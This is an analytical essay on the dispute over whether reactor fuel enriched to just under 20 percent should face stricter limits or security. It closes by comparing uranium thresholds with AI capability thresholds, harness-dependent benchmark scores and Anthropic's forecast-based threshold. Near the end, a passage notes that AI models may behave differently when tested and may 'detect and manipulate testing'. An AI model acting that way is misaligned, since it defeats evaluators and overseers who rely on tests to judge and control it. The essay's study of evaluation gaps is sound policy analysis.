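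Each of these plans would have to begin with an inventory of Iran's uranium. Inspectors could probably complete most of it by weighing what is left and comparing it with their records from June 2025, although material buried under a bombed plant would be hard to measure. They cannot do the same for centrifuges because they lost track of production in 2021, so negotiators would have to assume that Iran has more machines than it declares. The most useful protection against undeclared centrifuges is to keep Iran's uranium stock small and at low enrichment, so that even a hidden plant would still have to do most of the enrichment work.

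## The dispute over reactor fuel just below the line

Many new power reactor designs need fuel enriched to just under 20 percent, in far larger quantities than research reactors ever used. In June 2024, R. Scott Kemp of MIT and four other nuclear experts argued in *Science* that uranium well below 20 percent can be used in weapons. They wanted power reactor fuel either kept under 10 to 12 percent or guarded as strictly as HEU. Nuclear engineers replied that the case rested on a doubtful estimate and ignored what a lower limit would cost. The US government said in January 2025 that it was about to commission an independent study. Nearly two years later, there is no public sign that the study has begun, and enrichment companies have signed contracts to start delivering the fuel in 2029.

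### Why designers want 19.75 percent

According to Kemp and colleagues, extra uranium-235 almost always makes a reactor easier to design. Most designers therefore choose the highest enrichment they can, and they stop at 19.75 percent because governments discourage HEU use. Some designs need fuel this enriched much more than others do.

Very small reactors, often called microreactors, lose many neutrons through the surface of the core. Some could not start a chain reaction with ordinary fuel.

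Other designs use TRISO fuel, uranium spheres less than a millimetre across inside protective layers. It tolerates very high temperatures, so the reactor can supply industrial heat and cool itself without electricity after an accident. But dividing the uranium into so many tiny spheres exposes more surface, and Cosgrove and Read explain that uranium-238 then absorbs more neutrons. The cores also tend to be long and narrow to shed heat, and this shape lets more neutrons escape. Higher enrichment makes up for both losses.

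Fast reactors do not slow their neutrons, so their fuel needs more uranium-235. Engineers once wanted fast reactors mainly because they can turn uranium-238 into new fuel. That motive has faded, but these reactors also run hot and might convert some long-lived waste into shorter-lived material.

HALEU also lets a reactor run longer between refuellings. Prasad (2024), in *How robust is HALEU from a nonproliferation perspective?*, gives this as the reason for its popularity and names TerraPower, X-energy, BWX Technologies, Kairos and Oklo among the companies pursuing it. Maize, in *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons*, cites Edwin Lyman, one of Kemp's co-authors, as saying that fuel for TerraPower's 345-megawatt Natrium, a fast reactor, would average 18.5 percent enrichment and that Oklo's 50-megawatt Aurora would use 19.75 percent.

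Existing power stations are also moving to fuel enriched above 5 percent, though not nearly as far above. In September 2026 the fuel manufacturer Framatome announced the first contract to refuel an operating American reactor with such fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *Framatome secures first contract for higher enriched fuel* (2026). This fuel falls outside the dispute as long as it stays below 10 percent.

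### From kilograms to tonnes

The research reactors that American firms exported in the 1950s typically held 20 to 30 kilograms of uranium. In *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, Lyman (2025) estimates that the new power reactor projects need between hundreds of kilograms and tens of tonnes of HALEU.

A tonne of uranium enriched to 19.75 percent contains 197.5 kilograms of uranium-235. That is 2.6 significant quantities by the IAEA's measure for LEU, and it would be almost 8 if the agency counted the material as HEU. Thirty kilograms of the same uranium is less than a tenth of a significant quantity for LEU and about a quarter of one for HEU. The classification therefore made little practical difference for a single small research reactor, but it makes a large one for a power reactor.

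The American industry has wanted such quantities since at least 2018, when its lobby group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, asked the government to make available more than a hundred tons of HALEU a year by the late 2020s. Enriched to 19.75 percent, one year's supply would contain about as much uranium-235 as all the HEU the United States had exported by 1978.

Congress responded in 2020 by directing the Department of Energy to share HALEU with private companies. That October the department offered up to $4 billion in cost-shared funding for two demonstration reactors that each need several tonnes of HALEU. Congress later provided $700 million for civilian HALEU supplies and another $2.72 billion to subsidise private production of LEU, including HALEU. Britain announced in January 2024 that it would also subsidise production. By mid-2024 the US government was helping to fund more than ten reactor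 concepts whose cores would hold from several hundred to many thousands of kilograms of HALEU.

Kemp and colleagues think few people objected because generations of nuclear professionals had taken 20 percent as the technical boundary between weapons-usable and unusable uranium. Fuel at 19.75 percent therefore did not look like a weapons problem.

### The case for a lower limit

Ordinary reactor fuel is too dilute for a nuclear explosive, and only a few countries can enrich it further, so most governments that buy it can't turn it into weapon material. Kemp and colleagues argue that HALEU removes this obstacle, because a government or a thief could use it in a weapon without enriching it further.

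They base this on the 1954 advice from Los Alamos, later testimony by J. Carson Mark and their own estimate. Using published data and a simple formula from the early weapons programme, they put the practical limit at about 12 percent. They admit that a weapon made from such material would pose challenges, but see no convincing reason it could not be built. They add that the software and information needed to design weapons have spread around the world, which makes controlling the materials more important.

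On exports, they concluded that if HALEU became a standard fuel without new restrictions, countries that held it "would be only days away from a bomb". The IAEA's conversion times of one to three weeks for HEU give this some support, but they apply to a state that has everything else ready. Very few buyers of a power reactor would be in that position, so the phrase describes a country that has secretly completed the rest of a weapons programme.

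The article asked Congress to have NNSA commission a review by weapons laboratory experts. Because NNSA is part of the Department of Energy, which was spending heavily on HALEU, the authors also wanted an independent body with security clearances to check the result and publish an unclassified summary. They expected the review to produce a limit below 20 percent.

They proposed two remedies. One was to restrict power reactor fuel to less than 10 to 12 percent enrichment. The other was to let designers go higher but put large amounts of such fuel in Category I, where guards must prevent a theft and not merely detect it early. Much of the later criticism addressed the enrichment restriction but not the stricter protection.

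Their strongest argument is about quantity, and it does not depend on the 12 percent figure. Hafstad's rule and the later exemption both relied on holdings being small, but holdings at power reactors would not be. That is a good reason to reopen the question even if the practical limit turns out to be 15 or 18 percent.

### Objections to the estimate

Cosgrove and Read reject the formula. It gives a rough idea of how weapons made from the usual materials perform, but they see no reason to trust it for uranium at such low enrichment. They applied it to uranium at 6 percent, about the lowest enrichment that can sustain a chain reaction with fast neutrons. The formula predicted a large explosion there too, although Kemp and colleagues consider a weapon at that level impractically large. The formula therefore cannot by itself show where the practical limit lies.

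This is a good objection, but it doesn't show that a HALEU weapon would fail. Cosgrove and Read say that quantifying the difficulty is "nearly impossible without classified information". They know of no weapons laboratory that has tested such a device, and they take this as a sign that it would be a hard way to get a weapon. The evidence is weak, because the countries that ran those laboratories had plenty of HEU and plutonium and little reason to try.

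Both sides cite reactor-grade plutonium, which ordinary power reactors produce. The United States has tested a nuclear explosive made from it. Kemp and colleagues infer that weapon designers can overcome the drawbacks of a poor material. Cosgrove and Read point out that this plutonium is known to work in a weapon, yet countries accept the risk because removing it would probably mean giving up uranium-fuelled nuclear power. They ask why reactor fuel just below the 20 percent line should face a stricter rule when its danger is less proven.

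The comparison with plutonium in spent fuel is less favourable to HALEU than its proponents suggest. Spent fuel is intensely radioactive, which makes the plutonium hard to extract, whereas fresh HALEU fuel has no such protection. It would still need chemical processing, and how much depends on the type of fuel.

The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, criticized the article in an open letter to *Science*. The society said that the authors considered uranium weapons-usable merely because it has a finite critical mass. This misstates their position, since they drew the line at about 12 percent, twice the lowest enrichment at which uranium has a finite critical mass. The society's stronger objection was that some advanced fuels would be very hard or even impossible to use in a weapon. The *Science* article dealt mainly with HALEU's enrichment and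 quantity and said little about the form of the fuel.

The society also argued that existing safeguards work, because research reactors had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence that anyone had tried to divert or misuse it. Kemp, Lyman and Frank von Hippel replied in *Science* in January 2025 that the standards behind this record date from a time when only research reactors used HALEU, and in small amounts. Their reply is persuasive because, if most sites never held enough to be worth diverting, the absence of diversion shows little about how well inspectors would protect tonnes of it.

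Outside the exchange in *Science*, Energy for Growth Hub's *Dispelling Overblown Security Risks of Nuclear Exports* (2026) took a view similar to the society's. It called fears about small reactors in emerging economies valid but "highly overstated", because the institutions and technology around nuclear power make it extremely difficult to turn a reactor into a weapon. It still expects countries new to nuclear power to maintain site security and strong safeguards.

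### What J. Carson Mark told Congress

Mark testified in 1984 at a hearing on converting research reactors to LEU. His testimony carries more weight than outside estimates because he had led weapon design work at Los Alamos.

Kemp and colleagues cite Mark as confirming that HALEU is "weapons usable" down to 10 percent. Cosgrove and Read find this too categorical and quote him more fully. Mark said it was "possible on paper to imagine" an explosion at enrichments down to 10 percent, but that the penalties were "quite tremendous". He concluded that making a bomb was far harder than some people had claimed.

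The fuller quotations favour Cosgrove and Read on the wording. A weapon that a designer can imagine on paper is not yet usable in practice, and Mark did not say that a weapon becomes practical at 12 percent or any other enrichment. But he did not call 20 percent a safe limit either. He said that the difficulty grows as enrichment falls, which could be true whether a weapon is practical at 19 percent or only at much higher enrichment.

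Cosgrove and Read also note that Mark was willing to consider research reactor fuel at 50 percent, although the hearing was about a 20 percent limit. This shows that he thought a useful reactor was worth some risk. It is weaker evidence about power reactors, because a research reactor holds kilograms of uranium and Mark was not asked about sites with tonnes.

His warning against "blind black and white categorisation" applies to both sides of the dispute. It is a reason not to treat 19.75 percent fuel as harmless just because it is legally LEU, and also a reason not to draw a new line at 12 percent, since people might come to treat fuel below that line as harmless too.

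### What a lower limit would cost

Cosgrove and Read want regulators to weigh the proliferation risk against the reactors' benefits. They complain that Kemp and colleagues addressed those benefits in a single sentence, writing that a threshold of 10 to 12 percent for Category I protection would let many designs proceed "with only modest economic consequences".

The source for that sentence is the proceedings of a workshop on microreactor economics, which were labeled a work in progress. The only relevant result Cosgrove and Read found in them was that microreactors tend to be cheaper to run on fuel enriched to less than about 10 percent, because the very long-lived cores that higher enrichment makes possible bring little economic gain. That result does not apply to larger reactors, or to designs that use HALEU for some other reason.

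If a limit of 10 to 12 percent applied to all power reactor fuel, the effects would differ by design:

| Design | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Existing reactors using LEU+ | None |
| Larger reactors with TRISO fuel | Should be able to run below 10 percent |
| Smaller reactors with TRISO fuel | Not viable |
| Microreactors | The smallest could not work, others might be cheaper to run |
| Fast reactors | Impossible on uranium alone, possible with plutonium |

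Fast reactors are the most serious problem for the proposal. Cosgrove and Read say these reactors need uranium enriched above 12 percent, and the traditional alternative is plutonium, which is direct-use material by any standard. If a lower limit led developers to switch, they would be using a fuel whose weapons risk is established instead of one whose risk is disputed.

Some developers may use plutonium even if the limit stays at 20 percent. In June 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced advanced negotiations with industry on turning surplus government plutonium into reactor fuel. The 20 percent limit was still in place, so a stricter uranium rule did not prompt the talks. A lower limit would increase demand for plutonium fuel, but nobody in this exchange has estimated by how much.

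A lower limit might also increase the risk from spent fuel, since less enriched fuel generally produces more plutonium. Forsberg and Kadak (2025), in *Reducing Proliferation Risks with High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuels*, argue that TRISO fuel at 15 to 20 percent can significantly reduce proliferation risks compared with other fuels and reactor types. Their argument draws on the properties of spent fuel, whereas Kemp and colleagues worry about fresh fuel. Both could be right, in which case the best enrichment would depend on which is easier to divert from a given reactor.

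### Guarding the fuel instead

These costs would mostly disappear if regulators instead let designers use HALEU under stricter security. A fast reactor could still run on uranium enriched to 18.5 percent, but its owner would pay more for security. Neither Kemp and colleagues nor Cosgrove and Read estimate how much more.

Lyman has since argued that HALEU containing about 20 kilograms or more of uranium-235 is roughly as attractive as a Category I quantity of HEU or plutonium and should have similar protection. Present rules do not require that level of protection for any amount of HALEU. His threshold is four times the 5 kilograms that puts HEU in Category I, so it makes some allowance for the lower enrichment.

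The threshold of 20 kilograms of uranium-235 corresponds to about 100 kilograms of uranium enriched to 19.75 percent. The small research reactors of the 1950s would stay well below that. After conversion to LEU, Glaser's model 30-megawatt reactor would use 27 kilograms of uranium-235 a year, so its operator could stay below the threshold only by taking deliveries in smaller batches. Nearly all the power reactors in Lyman's survey would be above it, along with the plants that make their fuel.

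According to Lyman's summary, public reports from the American national laboratories describe the direct use of HALEU in weapons as impractical but not impossible. Each side of the dispute can cite part of that finding. How much a regulator should spend on preventing such use depends on whether the expected adversary is a gang of thieves or a government.

The American rules have changed little so far. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission meant to update its Category II requirements in a wider rule on nuclear material but cancelled the work in 2018, according to GAIN (2021), a Department of Energy initiative that supports reactor developers. The commission's staff planned to set security for HALEU sites case by case in the meantime. Its June 2026 proposal on physical security would require Category II sites to be able to delay a bulk theft. That would partly meet what Kemp and Lyman want, but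 HALEU would stay in Category II.

The commission has also proposed loosening other rules for the companies that would make and store the fuel. This second proposal covers licences for nuclear materials outside the reactor (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Licensing Rewrite for Advanced Nuclear Fuel Infrastructure*). The NRC calls the changes "deregulatory in nature" and would amend its storage rules to accommodate new and advanced fuels.

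Better guards would not stop the reactor's host government from taking the fuel, because the guards would answer to that government. To counter that, the IAEA could treat HALEU more like HEU, so that inspectors looked for smaller losses and found them sooner. This would require more inspections, and Moore says the agency is chronically short of money. He still thinks that if a state could divert enough for a weapon undetected under the present figures, the system has a gap that its members should recognise and keep under review.

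The American Nuclear Society objected strongly to the United States acting alone. It warned that a domestic rule at odds with the international consensus would damage the non-proliferation work of the United States and its allies. Kemp, Lyman and von Hippel answered that each state is responsible for its own nuclear security, and that American studies have often preceded international standards, as in 1954.

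The authors are more persuasive than the society on guards. The IAEA only recommends physical protection measures, and a country that exceeds them does not undermine anyone else's rules. The United States already departs from the IAEA elsewhere. Moore reports that the Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms as its significant quantity for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. The society's objection is stronger against a limit on enrichment. If only American companies had to stay below 12 percent, Russian or Chinese suppliers could still export reactors that run on 19.75 percent fuel, and the United States would have less say over the conditions.

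### The study that the US government promised

Everyone in the exchange accepted that the government should review the question. Cosgrove and Read called the request for a review reasonable but objected that Kemp and colleagues had said in advance what it should conclude. The American Nuclear Society made the same objection and said it deferred to NNSA on whether HALEU could be used in a weapon.

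Both sides also claimed support from a 2023 National Academies report on advanced reactors, written by a committee that included Lyman. Kemp and colleagues said the report had recommended a similar review of HALEU, while the society said that calling uranium enriched above 10 to 12 percent weapons-usable contradicted the report. Both claims can be true, because a committee can recommend a study without endorsing a new limit.

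NNSA's head, Jill Hruby, replied to the *Science* article on 2 January 2025. In her letter, reprinted in NNSA (2025), she wrote that the agency and its laboratories had regularly assessed the risks of HALEU, that the existing reports were largely classified, and that the agency was "finalizing plans to commission a National Academies report". She listed reactor type, enrichment, fuel quantity and fuel form as the factors that matter.

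Kemp welcomed the announcement and said the study would have to cover all the advanced fuel types as well as unusual weapon concepts. But Hruby left office that month with the change of administration. *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability*, a post by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, which von Hippel co-founded, said it was unclear whether her successor would be as open to the issue, though the study was still expected to go ahead.

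The National Academies have since held public webinars on related subjects. One, *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance, and Security by Design*, is about how AI could help analyse proliferation risks and monitor nuclear material. A webinar with a few invited speakers cannot replace a committee with access to classified work.

NNSA's position has also become more awkward, because the office that would naturally oversee a study now supplies the fuel. That office, which handles non-proliferation, wrote in July 2026 that it uses its expertise to "accelerate the American commercial nuclear industry", partly by diluting surplus HEU to HALEU for companies to use. It also helps those companies design safeguards and security into their plants, which is useful whatever the limit is. Kemp and colleagues wanted outside review because the Department of Energy was promoting the fuel.

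Lyman has continued to raise the issue, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 2025 that a declassified cable reinforced the concerns about HALEU.

### Fuel contracts

The longer the study is delayed, the less it matters, because developers are settling their designs and ordering fuel. In June 2026 the American enricher Centrus agreed to supply HALEU from its Ohio plant for up to five of Oklo's Aurora reactors, with deliveries from 2029, according to World Nuclear News' *Centrus, Oklo HALEU agreement to support reactor deployment* (2026). Three months later Centrus signed a contract with Antares, which is developing reactors for uses that include space and national security missions. World Nuclear News' *Antares, Centrus sign multi-year HALEU contract* (2026) reports that Antares's advance payments will help fund the expansion of Centrus's plant.

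In November, Urenco agreed to enrich uranium for Swedish developer Blykalla's first American unit. World Nuclear News' *Urenco, Blykalla sign HALEU deal* (2026) calls it the first HALEU enrichment contract for a commercial lead-cooled reactor.

Until these plants deliver, developers depend largely on government stocks. The Department of Energy has made three rounds of conditional allocations since April 2025. The latest, in July 2026, went to NASA for a nuclear-powered mission to Mars and to Radiant for a US Air Force microreactor, according to World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026). More could come from used fuel in storage. World Nuclear Association's *High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium (HALEU)* reports that the government's H Canyon facility received approval in 2026 to resume recovering uranium and aims to produce up to 22.8 tonnes of HALEU. That total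 is less than a quarter of the yearly supply the industry requested in 2018.

Production seems unlikely to catch up soon. GAO found that the Department of Energy had not documented any analysis of whether its actions, including the $1.8 billion in HALEU awards, would be enough to bring about commercial production. *Proliferation News October 8, 2026* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, announced a Carnegie report on the timing, "Can Nuclear Fuel be Delivered in Time to Power Advanced Nuclear Reactors?"

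The shortage is a serious problem for the industry, but it gives regulators some time. Large commercial deliveries are still about three years away, and a developer who learned now of a lower enrichment limit or a stricter security category could change its plans more cheaply than one with a finished reactor. Kemp and colleagues made the same point in 2024, saying that companies needed to know the risks early.

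### What a classified review could settle

A review with access to weapons data could determine whether HALEU is practical for a weapon and at what enrichment it stops being practical. The open literature cannot settle this, because the laboratories have test results and computer models that neither Kemp and colleagues nor Cosgrove and Read could use in print. Reviewers could also assess capable governments separately from terrorist groups, and fuel that is easy to process separately from fuel that is not. The published arguments often do not make these distinctions.

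If the reviewers found that even a capable government could not make a practical weapon from uranium at 19.75 percent, the main argument for a lower limit would fail. HALEU would still deserve attention in countries with centrifuges, because 90 percent of the enrichment work is already done, but a limit of 10 percent would do little to change that. If the reviewers found that such a weapon was practical, keeping tonnes of HALEU in Category II would be hard to defend.

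Findings about weapons cannot settle how much risk is worth taking for a reactor that supplies industrial heat or uses less uranium. Cosgrove and Read would presumably accept more risk than Lyman. A review also could not establish how developers would respond to a limit, how well inspectors would monitor much larger stocks, or whether other suppliers would follow the United States. Engineers, economists and diplomats would need to answer those questions, and most of the evidence is public.

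The government's existing classified assessments have not ended the dispute because outsiders can't examine them. An unclassified summary, checked by people who neither promote HALEU nor campaign against it, would help more than another internal report.

The reviewers might also conclude, as Hafstad did, that the danger depends on quantity as much as on enrichment. A flat limit of 10 or 12 percent would then be too strict for a laboratory with a few kilograms, while the 20 percent limit would be too loose for a power station with several tonnes. Lyman's threshold accounts for quantity, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could adopt a similar one for American sites without waiting for an international agreement.

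## What the line shows about thresholds for AI capability

Researchers who compare controls on AI with controls on uranium have mostly asked how governments could verify a limit. The 20 percent line is more useful for deciding what a limit should measure. AI developers set thresholds for dangerous abilities and test whether their models have reached them, but these tests don't measure how little further work a model below a threshold might need to cross it. Developers have tried to allow for this with safety margins, tougher tests and forecasts. In November 2026 the American company Anthropic said it had met one of its own thresholds because of what it expected from future models.

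### Comparisons between AI and uranium

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, treats specialised computer chips as the counterpart of uranium. Developers need thousands of them to train a large model, and inspectors could account for chips much as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material. Baker, who did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, found grounds for "qualified optimism" in the nuclear record. The strongest inspection systems had no known major failures, although an earlier IAEA system built around declared sites repeatedly missed secret ones. To match that record, governments would need a way to inspect chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and a limited inspection system they could expand later.

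In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) uses the comparison to propose an international AI agency and a treaty on chips. Many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield thinks regulating what a model can do would be more direct. But developers often learn this only after training, so governments use the amount of training computation as a proxy.

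AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects such borrowing, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology and too fundamentally different from nuclear technology. This is a serious objection to copying the IAEA or the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It is a weaker objection to comparing what the two kinds of threshold measure, because that comparison can hold even if AI and uranium have little else in common.

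### Present ability and remaining effort

Uranium enriched to 19.75 percent is legally low-enriched, although about 90 percent of the enrichment work needed to make weapon-grade uranium is already done. The classification describes the material correctly, and it misleads people only when they use it to judge how close the holder is to having weapon-grade uranium.

People can misread test scores in the same way. An evaluator gives a model a set of tasks and counts how many it completes. A low score means the model did not show the ability being tested with the instructions, tools and amount of computation it was given. Someone else could write better instructions, connect the model to other software, let it compute for longer on each answer, or fine-tune it (train it a little further on chosen examples). If a modest effort of this kind would produce the dangerous ability, the model has it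 as a latent capability.

| | Uranium | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Present state | Enrichment level | Test score |
| Line | 20 percent | Capability threshold |
| Remaining effort | Separative work up to 90 percent | Better instructions, tools, fine-tuning, more computation per answer |
| What supplies the effort | Centrifuges | Chips, engineers and other AI models |

A test can show fairly well whether a model is dangerous as its developer has set it up. How close someone who holds the model is to having a dangerous one depends on the factors in the last two rows of the table, just as breakout time depends on uranium stocks and centrifuges.

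Developers have known about the problem for years. In 2023 Tom Davidson and three colleagues reviewed ways of improving a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser. Most of these improvements raised test scores at least as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. The models they studied are long out of date, but similar gaps have appeared in 2026.

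### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. ARC Prize, which runs it, tests models with two kinds of harness, the software that surrounds a model and controls what it can remember and use. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

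In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the adapted one. In November, ARC Prize listed the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, at 100 percent.

The weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds, were the same in both of GPT-6 Astra's runs. If a regulator had set a limit at 80 percent on this test, the model would have been well below or well above it depending on the harness. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the lower one. By contrast, an enrichment plant always has to do more separative work to take the same feed to a higher level with the same tails.

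An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown a larger proportional gain. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics but scored poorly on the test. When OpenAI changed the harness so that the model kept its reasoning and condensed long conversations, its score tripled. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings.

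For a safety threshold, the higher score matters more, because people who want to misuse a model can choose whatever software works best. One could argue that the lower score is the true measure of the model and that the rest comes from the software. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* took this view of OpenAI's claims for GPT-6 Astra. A standard harness does make comparisons between models fairer.

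These results come from puzzles, so they don't measure how much dangerous ability in biology or hacking an evaluator might miss by using a weak harness. They also involve no fine-tuning. But they show that an evaluator can badly underestimate a leading model through an ordinary choice of settings, without anyone intending to deceive.

### How large should a safety margin be?

Developers can allow for latent capability by acting before a model reaches the threshold. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a set of voluntary safety rules that the company has since rewritten, allowed it to release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold.

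Reactor designers who specify 19.75 percent fuel also leave a margin, but only for measurement error and variation in manufacturing. An AI developer has to guess what someone might do to the model later, and the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest how hard that is. A margin of 10 or 20 points below the threshold would have been too small for GPT-6 Astra, whose two scores were 37 points apart. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the developer would have needed to allow for a threefold increase. Developers can't safely apply either figure to another test or model.

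"Sufficiently far" is also like the condition that caused trouble in converting research reactors, where operators could decide for themselves whether a loss of performance was "marginal". The thresholds themselves were often no more exact. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic 25 percent for defining its thresholds in numbers. The raters found one threshold for AI research quite precise, but Anthropic had not indicated how it would measure it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly criticizes threshold definitions across the industry as "largely qualitative and/or capability-based".

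A developer could instead set several thresholds, each with stricter safeguards than the last. The American security rules already do something like this for uranium between 10 and 20 percent. In the current version of the policy, Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger lighter safeguards. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had given the company a reason to do so in May, when its reviewers thought Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research at an earlier stage than the one the report addressed.

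### Testing a model after improving it

Evaluators can also do some of the remaining work themselves by fine-tuning the model on similar tasks and giving it good tools and plenty of computation before they test it. If it still fails, that is much better evidence of safety than a low score from the model as released.

Such a test can show that an ability is within reach, but it cannot prove that one is out of reach, because another team might find a better method. How informative it is depends on how the evaluators' effort compares with that of the people they are worried about. A week of fine-tuning by two engineers is some evidence of what a small criminal group could do, but very little evidence of what a government laboratory could do. The dispute over HALEU raises the same difficulty, since a state might be able to use fuel that thieves could not.

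Anyone who writes a threshold into law or a treaty would therefore have to specify the effort put into reaching a score as well as the score itself. One of Baker's examples of a possible international rule is that developers stop training a model when its hacking ability reaches a certain level on "some objective benchmark". The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that a benchmark alone would be inadequate. The parties would also have to agree on the harness, the amount of fine-tuning and the budget for each answer, and revise all three as methods improved.

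*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November post from METR (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. A model may even behave differently when it is being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Inspectors who measure enrichment have to watch for deception by a government, but the uranium itself does not respond to being tested.

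### Anthropic's forecast-based threshold

The threshold that Anthropic says it has met concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company fears that this speed-up could bring on other dangers very quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is for models to become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" that AI capabilities are improving at double both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it saw, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much. Automated research must also plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

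Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computation triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double pace therefore brings a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified the wording because readers could take an earlier version to mean either that capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. Those are different thresholds, since doubling the work that goes into research does not necessarily double the progress.

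In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold but was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the figures in the private version of the risk report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the company had not yet reached the threshold.

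Proportionally, 1.97 is about as far below 2 as 19.75 percent is below 20. But laboratories can measure enrichment precisely enough to make a quarter of a percentage point a real margin, and nobody can measure the pace of AI progress nearly that well. In a later assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

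The same evidence led people to different conclusions. On 6 November, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen its unredacted version. Four days later, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models", and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current ones.

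A day before the filing, Anthropic had published a safety document saying that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. Similarly, all of a country's uranium can be LEU while its government has the stocks and centrifuges to reach weapon grade soon.

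### Is a forecast a better trigger?

The best argument for a forecast-based threshold is that measurements arrive late. By the time test scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind those scores is over. Anthropic first warned investors in October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened to it. A threshold based on observed results would tend to trigger after safeguards were most needed.

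The negotiators of 2015 had a similar aim when they sought a year's warning of an Iranian breakout, but outsiders can check an estimate of breakout time much more easily than a forecast of AI progress. Before 2025 the IAEA published how much uranium Iran had at each enrichment level, and the formula for separative work is in textbooks. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. According to Zinner, the redacted material included forecasts for future models. Commercial secrecy is a legitimate concern, but it means the public has to take the most important part of the judgement on trust.

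A company that decides whether it has met its own threshold also has mixed incentives. It may delay the declaration to avoid costs and scrutiny. It may also declare early, since doing so does the company little harm if few obligations follow, and investors could even take it as good news about the company's technology. Giving outside evaluators such as METR access reduces the problem if they can publish enough for others to judge their work.

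The consequences of Anthropic's declaration are still unclear, as the company says it is "evaluating the implications". Its policy includes plans to log all critical AI development, have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour, and publish the findings for outside review. Anthropic recommends more demanding measures, such as protecting models from well-resourced governments, for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them alone. An early warning helps only if someone intends to act on it, just as a year of breakout time would have helped little if governments had no plan for responding.

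### Where the comparison breaks down

AI has no equivalent of the separative work unit. Two analysts who calculate the separative work needed to enrich a stock of LEU to weapon grade will get the same answer. The nearest thing in AI may be the "compute-equivalent gain" that Davidson and colleagues proposed in 2023, which expresses an improvement as the extra training computation that would have raised a model's score by the same amount. But the same improvement can help a great deal with one task and hardly at all with another, so its compute-equivalent gain depends on the task.

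Scores from different tests can't be put on one scale either. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the series, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.8 percent. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize lists them at 2.55 and 97.72 percent. Differences in harness may account for part of the ARC-AGI-3 gap, but someone who had seen only the ARC-AGI-2 scores would have thought the models were fairly close.

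A common unit for AI capability would help, but people could still disagree about when a threshold has been reached. Nuclear analysts have a common unit, yet the Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds no clear agreement among them on how to tell when a state has reached the threshold of a nuclear weapon. Possible signs include enriching uranium above 20 percent and experimenting with implosions.

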